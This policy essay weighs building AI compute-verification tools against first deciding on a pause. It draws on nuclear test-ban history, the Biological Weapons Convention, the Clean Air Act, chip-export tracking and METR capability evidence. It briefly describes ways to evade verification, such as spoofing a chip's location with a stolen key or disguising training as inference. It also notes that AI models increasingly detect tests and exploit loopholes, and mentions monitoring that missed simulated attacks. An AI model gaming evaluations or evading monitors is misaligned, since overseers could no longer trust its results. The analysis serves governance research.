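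Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva for seven weeks that summer. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* described their design for a worldwide network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about 10 on ships. Underground tests were the hardest to detect because a small bomb exploding in rock shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The experts had seismic data from only one underground explosion, an American test called Rainier of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tonnes of TNT). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes their estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land would be indistinguishable from underground explosions of about five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit those sites.

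The experts concluded that the system was technically feasible. Eisenhower accepted their report on 22 August, the day after the conference ended, and offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began. Negotiations opened ten weeks later, on 31 October. This is good evidence that technical work can speed up a decision, although the leaders had asked for the work because they were already under pressure to decide.

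Eisenhower's offer also gave American weapons laboratories a deadline. They carried out 37 tests in Nevada that autumn, 29 of them in October. AI companies might similarly rush to finish work before a pause if a government announced the start date well in advance.

Some of the Nevada tests were underground, and their seismic recordings soon undermined the experts' design. The recordings showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. One scientist told American officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The White House made the finding public on 5 January 1959, barely two months into the negotiations. Soviet negotiators regarded the technical question as settled and at first refused to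 reopen it.

Later that year Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a country could muffle the shock from a bomb by a factor of up to 300 if it set the bomb off in a large underground cavity. This was a useful discovery, and the Institute for Progress hopes to encourage similar ones by paying teams to cheat on a mock AI agreement. But Latter's result also gave opponents of a test ban another reason to say that nobody could verify one. Anyone who tests AI monitoring equipment properly will find weaknesses too, and opponents of a slowdown will be able to cite them.

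Governments can also find technical doubts convenient. The new seismic data were real, but the State Department memorandum also records the view that the United States would be in "a far better public relations position" if the talks broke down over the technical issue of controls than over the political issue of the link to wider disarmament.

### What the 1963 treaty left out

By early 1963 the United States wanted inspectors to visit seven suspicious events on Soviet territory each year, and the Soviet Union, which feared spying, would accept at most three. Suppose a country has 100 suspicious events in a year and ten of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test, three inspections have about a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one, and seven have about a 53 per cent chance. Seismologists could help calculate these chances, but they could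 not tell a president what chance of catching a cheat was high enough.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided the disagreement by leaving underground tests legal. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each country could do most of the monitoring with its own equipment. Negotiators finished it in less than two weeks in Moscow in July 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August, almost five years after the experts' report, although nobody had built the network that the experts designed.

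Richards, a Columbia University seismologist, and Zavales, a US Defense Department official, wrote that in 1963 people generally thought seismic methods were inadequate for monitoring underground explosions. Over the next 30 years, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, which showed that the methods worked much better than negotiators had believed. By the late 1960s seismologists had reached the standard that governments had wanted in 1963, which the network proposed in 1958 would have far exceeded.

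So the technical work helped negotiations start sooner, but the doubts it raised later helped keep underground tests out of the treaty. Those tests were also left out because both governments wanted to keep developing weapons, and underground testing let them do so. Still, if leaders had accepted an imperfect network in 1958 and improved it as the data came in, they might have got a much broader ban.

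The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had also stopped testing for almost three years without any network. Their moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Better monitoring would not have prevented this, because the Soviet government left the moratorium openly, announcing beforehand that it would test again. More nuclear explosions took place in 1962 than in any other year, but the treaty still followed within two years of the moratorium's end. That is some reassurance for people who worry that a failed AI pause would rule out another, though the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given the American and Soviet leaders a strong new reason to agree.

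The talks also brought money into research. In 1959 the United States began Project Vela, a large programme to improve the detection of nuclear explosions, which paid for seismic stations around the world. Supporters of deciding first expect a political commitment to attract funding for the technical tools, and in this case the negotiations attracted funding before they had produced an agreement.

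### Eighteen years of preparation

In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. It had no treaty to prepare for. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests from 1977 to 1980, but the talks failed and the group carried on. In 1984 it ran its first worldwide trial, in which dozens of countries exchanged measurements from their stations. A second trial in 1991 added full seismic recordings, and a third began in 1995.

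The group's instructions barred it from judging whether its system would be good enough to verify a test ban. This probably helped it survive, because governments that disagreed about a ban could all send scientists. "Pacing the Frontier" similarly asked for tools without saying whether anyone should slow down. But the restriction also kept the group from settling how much uncertainty governments could accept, the question that had divided them in 1963.

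Work outside governments mattered too. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet government had long resisted foreign monitoring on its soil, but it let in the group's American scientists. Charitable funders who want to begin AI verification before Washington does can reasonably take encouragement from this, although Mikhail Gorbachev had already paused Soviet tests and wanted the United States to do the same.

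Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and the United States and Russia had stopped testing. By then the experts had been working for almost 18 years. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in about two and a half years, and it opened for signature in September 1996. Its monitoring system includes 170 seismic stations, about as many as the 1958 experts wanted on land.

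The group's work did little to make the negotiations start sooner, but it almost certainly shortened them. Negotiators could start from a system that scientists had already tested on a large scale, and the third trial ran during the talks. The negotiators in 1958 had started from a paper design based on one explosion, and new data overturned that design within months. If a government expects hard bargaining about accuracy in AI regulation, this favours a tested prototype over a specification.

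Governments could also use a group like this to look busy. They carried out hundreds of nuclear tests while the experts worked, and the group's instructions did not require anyone to stop. The treaty has still not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so. The monitoring system already works and has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, but that has not been enough to persuade those nine states.

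### A treaty without verification

Countries agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention before anyone had designed a reliable way to check laboratories for violations. Britain proposed a ban in 1969, and President Nixon gave up American biological weapons the same year. Countries began signing the convention in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Laboratories were hard to check because much of the equipment for making a weapon can also be used to make vaccines. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

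The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the convention gave them no way to send inspectors, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention took 19 years to ask for a study of verification. In 1991 they set up a group of experts, which examined 21 possible measures, such as declarations, sampling and inspections. Two years later the group reported that some of them could be useful, especially in combination. Negotiations began in 1995 on a protocol that would have added an inspection system to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would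 put commercial and defence secrets at risk, and negotiators never revived it.

This is a serious problem for the view that an early decision will lead people to develop the tools. The convention set no deadline for verification and no penalty for going without it, so most members could leave things as they were. The experts' study took only two years, which suggests that a lack of technical work was not the main obstacle.

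Supporters of deciding first can reply that the alternative in 1972 was probably no convention, because the Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors. The convention made biological weapons illegal for states that might otherwise have built them. This benefit is real but hard to measure, and the convention did not restrain the Soviet Union, one of the two strongest military powers. That is a discouraging result for an AI rule that depends on the United States and China trusting each other.

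### Car makers and the Clean Air Act

An early decision worked much better in the American car industry. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by the following year. No car in mass production could meet these limits. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main author, wanted Congress to base the limits on what public health required, whether or not the industry already knew how to comply.

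The manufacturers said they could not do it in time. In 1973, after a court told the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its refusal to delay, the agency gave them another year and set weaker temporary limits. Those limits were still strict enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, by the 1975 model year. Congress then postponed the full limits twice more. Car makers had to meet the original hydrocarbon limit in 1980 and the original carbon monoxide limit in 1981, but Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxides limit.

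So the decision produced the technology within about five years and the full result, for two of the three pollutants, in about ten. The law gave companies a strong reason to develop the technology, because they could not legally sell a car that failed and faced fines of up to $10,000 for each one they sold anyway. By contrast, a country lost nothing by having no means of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. MIRI's draft AI treaty would create an incentive like the Clean Air Act's. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify, so owners of idle chips would have a good reason to pay for better verification equipment.

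But regulators in 1970 already knew how to measure exhaust, by running a car on rollers in a laboratory and analysing what came out of the tailpipe. For AI, much of what is missing is the measuring equipment. Carmakers had to invent a cleaner car to comply, whereas an AI company can comply with a pause by stopping training. Congress also had power over the carmakers because they sold cars in the United States. It would have no such power over a Chinese AI lab.

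A company can cheat even a good test if it prepares for it. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had written software that detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions only during it. Researchers had discovered the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. An operator could similarly try to disguise training as inference, so inspectors should not let companies know exactly when and how they will check.

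### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Advocates of AI controls often point to arms control. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that governments should start building a "Compute Pause Button" now. They draw on nuclear non-proliferation, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate their export controls. These examples show that states can agree to restrict dangerous technology and sometimes to inspect each other, but they are weaker evidence about whether the equipment or the agreement should come first.

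Four cases are also too few to establish a rule, and anyone who selects them already knows how they ended. A different selection could favour a different order. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles and relied on spy satellites to check compliance. The satellites came first, but their builders wanted them for military intelligence, not to verify a treaty. We also can't know whether a test ban would have come sooner without the Conference of Experts.

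A country can detect another country's underground nuclear explosion from its own territory by recording the seismic waves. A training run produces no comparable signal, so an inspector needs access to a data centre's building, cables or records to learn what its chips are doing. An AI agreement therefore needs more cooperation from the start than a test ban did, and engineers can do less in advance without the consent of the country they want to monitor.

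Seismologists also had plenty of time. The shock from a five-kiloton explosion in a given kind of rock was no smaller in 1990 than in 1960, so almost every improvement in their instruments brought them closer to what governments wanted. In AI, by contrast, better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model requires, by a factor of three to six a year on the estimates discussed earlier. Equipment that waits 18 years for a political opening, as the seismic network did, could therefore be useless when the opening comes. This weakens the case for slow preparation, but it also adds risk to any decision that depends on equipment nobody has begun to build.

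### Tracking exported chips

American chip exports are a test of the same question, and the outcome is still open. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify where their chips are.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply comes back within five milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore is not in China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy. A smuggler cannot make the signal travel faster, so the most promising way to cheat is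 to steal the chip's secret key and have another machine reply from a permitted location.

An earlier design study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, found that software of this kind seemed feasible and relatively cheap. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have since compared five kinds of check, including inspections by video and by mail. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in an interview that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than timed signals. Feldgoise added that timed signals still have serious limitations and that inspections would be a useful supplement.

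A basic design therefore existed before Congress came close to requiring one, but events did more than research to advance the bill. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a House committee approved it in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which was not yet law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it within days.

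The bill's supporters have left much of the design to officials. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers could all meet the requirement in the committee's version. It estimated that the Commerce Department would need about ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. An amendment that the bill's House sponsor offered to the defence bill in June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out a timetable:

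| Time after the law takes effect | What the Commerce Department would do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Issue final rules and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years, then every year for three years | Assess whether better mechanisms are available |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Require the better mechanisms, if it chooses to |

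The first requirement would cover only techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. Congress would order companies to use a tool before officials had chosen one, but unlike in 1970, it would not force them to invent anything. It would leave harder inventions to the later assessments, after which officials could decide not to require them. The amendment also states that it does not direct officials to require off switches or physical hardware changes for checking location. That answers some of Nvidia's objections, but it also means the law would do little to produce the more secure chips that a treaty might need.

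The prospect of a law may already have had some effect. Nvidia offered its tracking software after the bill appeared, and made it compulsory for some foreign customers eight days before the defence bill's text came out. The company was also dealing with a smuggling scandal, so the bill was not the only pressure on it. As with the car makers, industry pressure may also have caused delay. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal background, compares two versions of the bill and finds that the deadline for the first mechanisms grew from 180 days to a year. Rehman suspects lobbying. If the final law keeps the longer timetable and takes effect this month, exporters will need a basic mechanism by December 2027, but might not need an improved one until about the end of 2030.

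Rehman also points out that the bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Such a record could later help inspectors find chips under an international agreement. It would omit chips inside the United States, because Huizenga's amendment does not apply to them, so China would need another way to check on American companies.

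## What decision-makers need to know first

Engineers can test how accurately a chip reports its location, but only Chinese officials can say whether China would accept the report, and they may not say until someone makes them an offer. How much a government needs to know also depends on what it plans to do. Research on tools costs little and is easy to stop. Installing equipment in data centres costs much more and gives whoever controls it new powers, and a pause interrupts a whole industry.

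### Six facts and how to learn them

| What a government needs to know | Where the answer mainly comes from | Which decision needs it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely and how near the danger is | Testing AI systems | Research needs a rough idea, equipment a better one, and a pause the best available |
| How long the tools take | Design work | Installing equipment, or ordering a pause that depends on it |
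| What a stop would cost | Design work and companies' records | Ordering a pause |
| Whether rival states would join | Negotiation | Ordering a pause longer than the country's lead |
| What people would do with the time gained | Testing AI systems and safety methods | Ordering a pause |
| What would end the pause | Negotiation, informed by tests | Ordering a pause |

Based on published lead times, secure chips and built-in meters would be in wide use sometime between the end of 2028 and the end of 2034. Another round of estimates probably wouldn't narrow that range much, but six months spent building a prototype might. A government that won't fund the work until it knows how long the work will take therefore can't meet its own condition, because it would need to fund some of the work to find out.

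The cost of a stop depends partly on the technical design work, since better instruments would let inspectors leave more existing services running. Economists could use companies' records of revenue and chip use to estimate the value of the services that had to shut down. Valuing what the models that were never trained would have done, such as helping to discover a medicine, would be much harder.

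Intelligence agencies can estimate how far behind China is, but not what it would agree to. American officials also need to know what they would lose if China stayed out. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models whose answers they could use to train their own. If so, the United States could slow down alone for longer than its current lead suggests. Engineers would also learn from talks how many foreign inspectors they could count on.

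Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. A company could test part of that claim before anyone orders a pause by giving a team of safety researchers more chips and six months to work on a hard problem, such as catching the 20 simulated attacks that Anthropic's monitoring missed every time. If much more effort brought little progress, a year's pause would look less useful.

Governments would have to negotiate how a pause would end before it began, because the rule for what happens if they later disagree favours one side. If the pause lapses after two years unless everyone renews it, a country that wants to resume development can let it expire. If it continues until everyone agrees that AI is safe, any country can prolong it by withholding agreement. Tests can inform the decision to end the pause, but the countries still have to decide which results are good enough.

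### How fast AI is improving

Much of the public evidence on how near the danger is comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Publicly available models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

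A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the standard method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on every task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A 27-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

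Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. At that rate, horizons would grow from 27 hours to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the end of 2027. Over the three years that monitoring equipment might take to build, they would grow a thousandfold, to more than 13 years of one person's work. Nobody can be confident that the trend will last that long, but a three-year plan that assumes AI will stay roughly as it is now relies on a much less plausible forecast.

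The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate of a model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted under a pseudonym (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, including tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, but at the current pace an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches a given level by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time might be wrong too.

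A single uncertain measurement would be a poor trigger for a pause, because it can change even an expert's mind. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66), up from about five for the previous leader. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, then called the January forecast much too conservative. November's figure of up to 27 hours was close to the January guess, although the two are not strictly comparable because METR had changed its tasks by then.

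Time horizons are also a poor measure of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but a computer can't check whether a research direction is a good choice. If AI stays weak at such judgements, people will remain a bottleneck in AI research for longer than time horizons suggest.

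The writer Ramez Naam raises a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares the forecasts with records of how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI. One extrapolation put the longest tasks that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time in September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the length Naam finds in OpenAI's records (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length in Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's own measurements. METR's 27-hour figure is for tasks that models complete only half the time, and the tasks they can complete 80 per cent of the time are shorter.

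Even a gap that large might close quickly. If AI's performance on real work is 133 times behind but doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach today's extrapolated level in about 25 months. But Naam also finds that the task length in OpenAI's records grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, governments may have many more years. Regulators should therefore want to know how quickly AI is improving at real research, which companies can already work out from their records.

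### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimate that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, a year brings about 23 months of progress at the old pace. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, or about 17 months. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its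 models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. This is a problem for compute governance, because a regulator who watched only the size of training runs could have missed the change. The regulator would also have needed to know how the company's researchers were using AI.

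Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, separates how soon AI will fully automate AI research from how fast progress will be afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Researchers need both ideas and chips for experiments, and a chip shortage might still hold them back, although it has not prevented the acceleration so far.

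How well compute governance tools would work also depends on whether researchers run short of chips for experiments. If they do, a cap on research compute could slow them a great deal. If AI keeps finding better methods with the chips it already has, the cap would do less, and the government would have less time to notice the progress.

Legislators cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Anthropic may be right, but Congress could require the company to show officials the evidence in confidence without waiting for anyone to design a chip.

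### Acting early or waiting for proof

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The report does not recommend any policy. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations helped guide it.

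The report, published in February, itself illustrates the dilemma, because it covers only evidence published before December 2025, and the newest of that evidence is now a year old. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. The Hugging Face breach in July fell far short of that, but an official relying on the report would have had little warning of it.

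Waiting may not produce conclusive evidence about AI's risks. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence for some risks, such as AI's effect on cybersecurity. For risks from future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Conclusive evidence that people can lose control of an AI system might come only when it happens. Tests are also becoming harder to trust, because AI models more often detect that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the test. Officials who wait a year may therefore have more test results but less reason to trust those that suggest a system is safe.

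Acting early also has risks. If President Biden's reporting threshold had stayed in force, officials might have kept applying it even as better algorithms made it obsolete. Research carries much less of this risk, because a government can cancel an unsuccessful project without changing any company's operations.

Governments could reduce the dilemma by deciding in advance what they would do if certain evidence appeared. Companies already set such thresholds for themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers one of them, Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

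METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing, and horizons double in about that time. If a government tied a pause to a threshold like this one, it would have to set the threshold well below the dangerous level and give outsiders access to models before they were finished. It would also need a rule for handling a finding that a crossing was "plausible". Treating a plausible crossing as a real one would cause more false alarms, which might be acceptable if an alarm led to installing monitoring equipment rather than an immediate halt.

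### A worked example with invented numbers

Someone who can't settle these questions can still work out what they would have to believe for early preparation to be worthwhile. Preparation here means both developing the tools and installing them. It pays if

p(q − r)L > C + mM

where:

- p is the chance that a pause will be needed
- q is the chance that the tools work in time if people start early
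- r is the chance that they work in time if people don't
- L is the loss if a pause is needed and the tools don't work
- C is the cost of preparing
- m is the chance that somebody misuses the tools, and M is the harm if they do

The left side is the expected loss that preparation prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes, including the expected harm from misuse, such as a needless slowdown or a government using the equipment against its critics.

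All the numbers here are invented. Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.6, r is 0.2, L is 100, C is 1, m is 0.05 and M is 40. Preparation prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) × 100 = 8 and costs 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3, so it is worthwhile. If the other numbers stay the same, it remains worthwhile as long as p, the chance of needing a pause, is above 0.075. Expected misuse makes up two-thirds of the cost, so a safeguard that halved the chance of misuse would help more than halving the price of the equipment.

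Preparation may also delay the decision, as in the cases where governments used unfinished technical work as a reason to wait. If it adds a 0.1 chance that governments decide too late on a needed pause, q falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and preparation is worthwhile only if p is above 0.10. If p is 0.2, preparation stops being worthwhile once the added chance of delay exceeds 0.25. If that added chance reaches 0.4, preparation has no benefit, because the tools help no more often than they would have without early work. People who would build first and people who would decide first could therefore agree on every other number and still disagree about preparation because they expect different chances of delay.

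Installing the equipment also requires more confidence that a pause will be needed than research does. Suppose research alone costs 0.1, carries a 0.005 chance of the same misuse and raises the chance of working tools from 0.2 to 0.4. Its total cost, including the misuse risk, is then 0.3, and it is worthwhile if p, the chance of needing a pause, is above 0.015. Installing the equipment would add the remaining 2.7 of the cost and raise the chance of working tools from 0.4 to 0.6, which is worthwhile only if p is above 0.135. Someone who puts p at 5 per cent should therefore fund the research but not install the equipment unless new evidence raises the estimate.

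The formula treats tools as either working or failing, although an imperfect meter might still catch most cheating. It also assumes that a government prepares all at once, when it could start with a prototype and stop if the results were bad. The chance of needing a pause may depend on the tools themselves, because rival states might agree to slow down before the danger becomes acute if they had a way to check compliance. No one can measure p. METR's results are a reason to raise it, but two careful readers' estimates could still differ by a factor of ten.

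The biggest omission is the option to stop immediately. With the original numbers, a government that prepares still has an expected loss of 11, made up of 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8 from tools that fail and the 3 it spends. If it could instead stop now with inspectors and power meters, and this had a 50 per cent chance of preventing the loss if the danger is real, its expected loss would be 10 before the cost of stopping. Stopping would then be better only if it cost less than 1. With an 80 per cent chance, the expected loss would fall to 4, and the government could accept a cost of up to 7.

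That comparison slightly favours preparation, because it ignores the losses from a pause that a prepared government might order later. A government could also build better tools during a stop, which would reduce the losses as more chips came back into use. The answer therefore depends heavily on how well a crude stop would hold, and no government has tried one.
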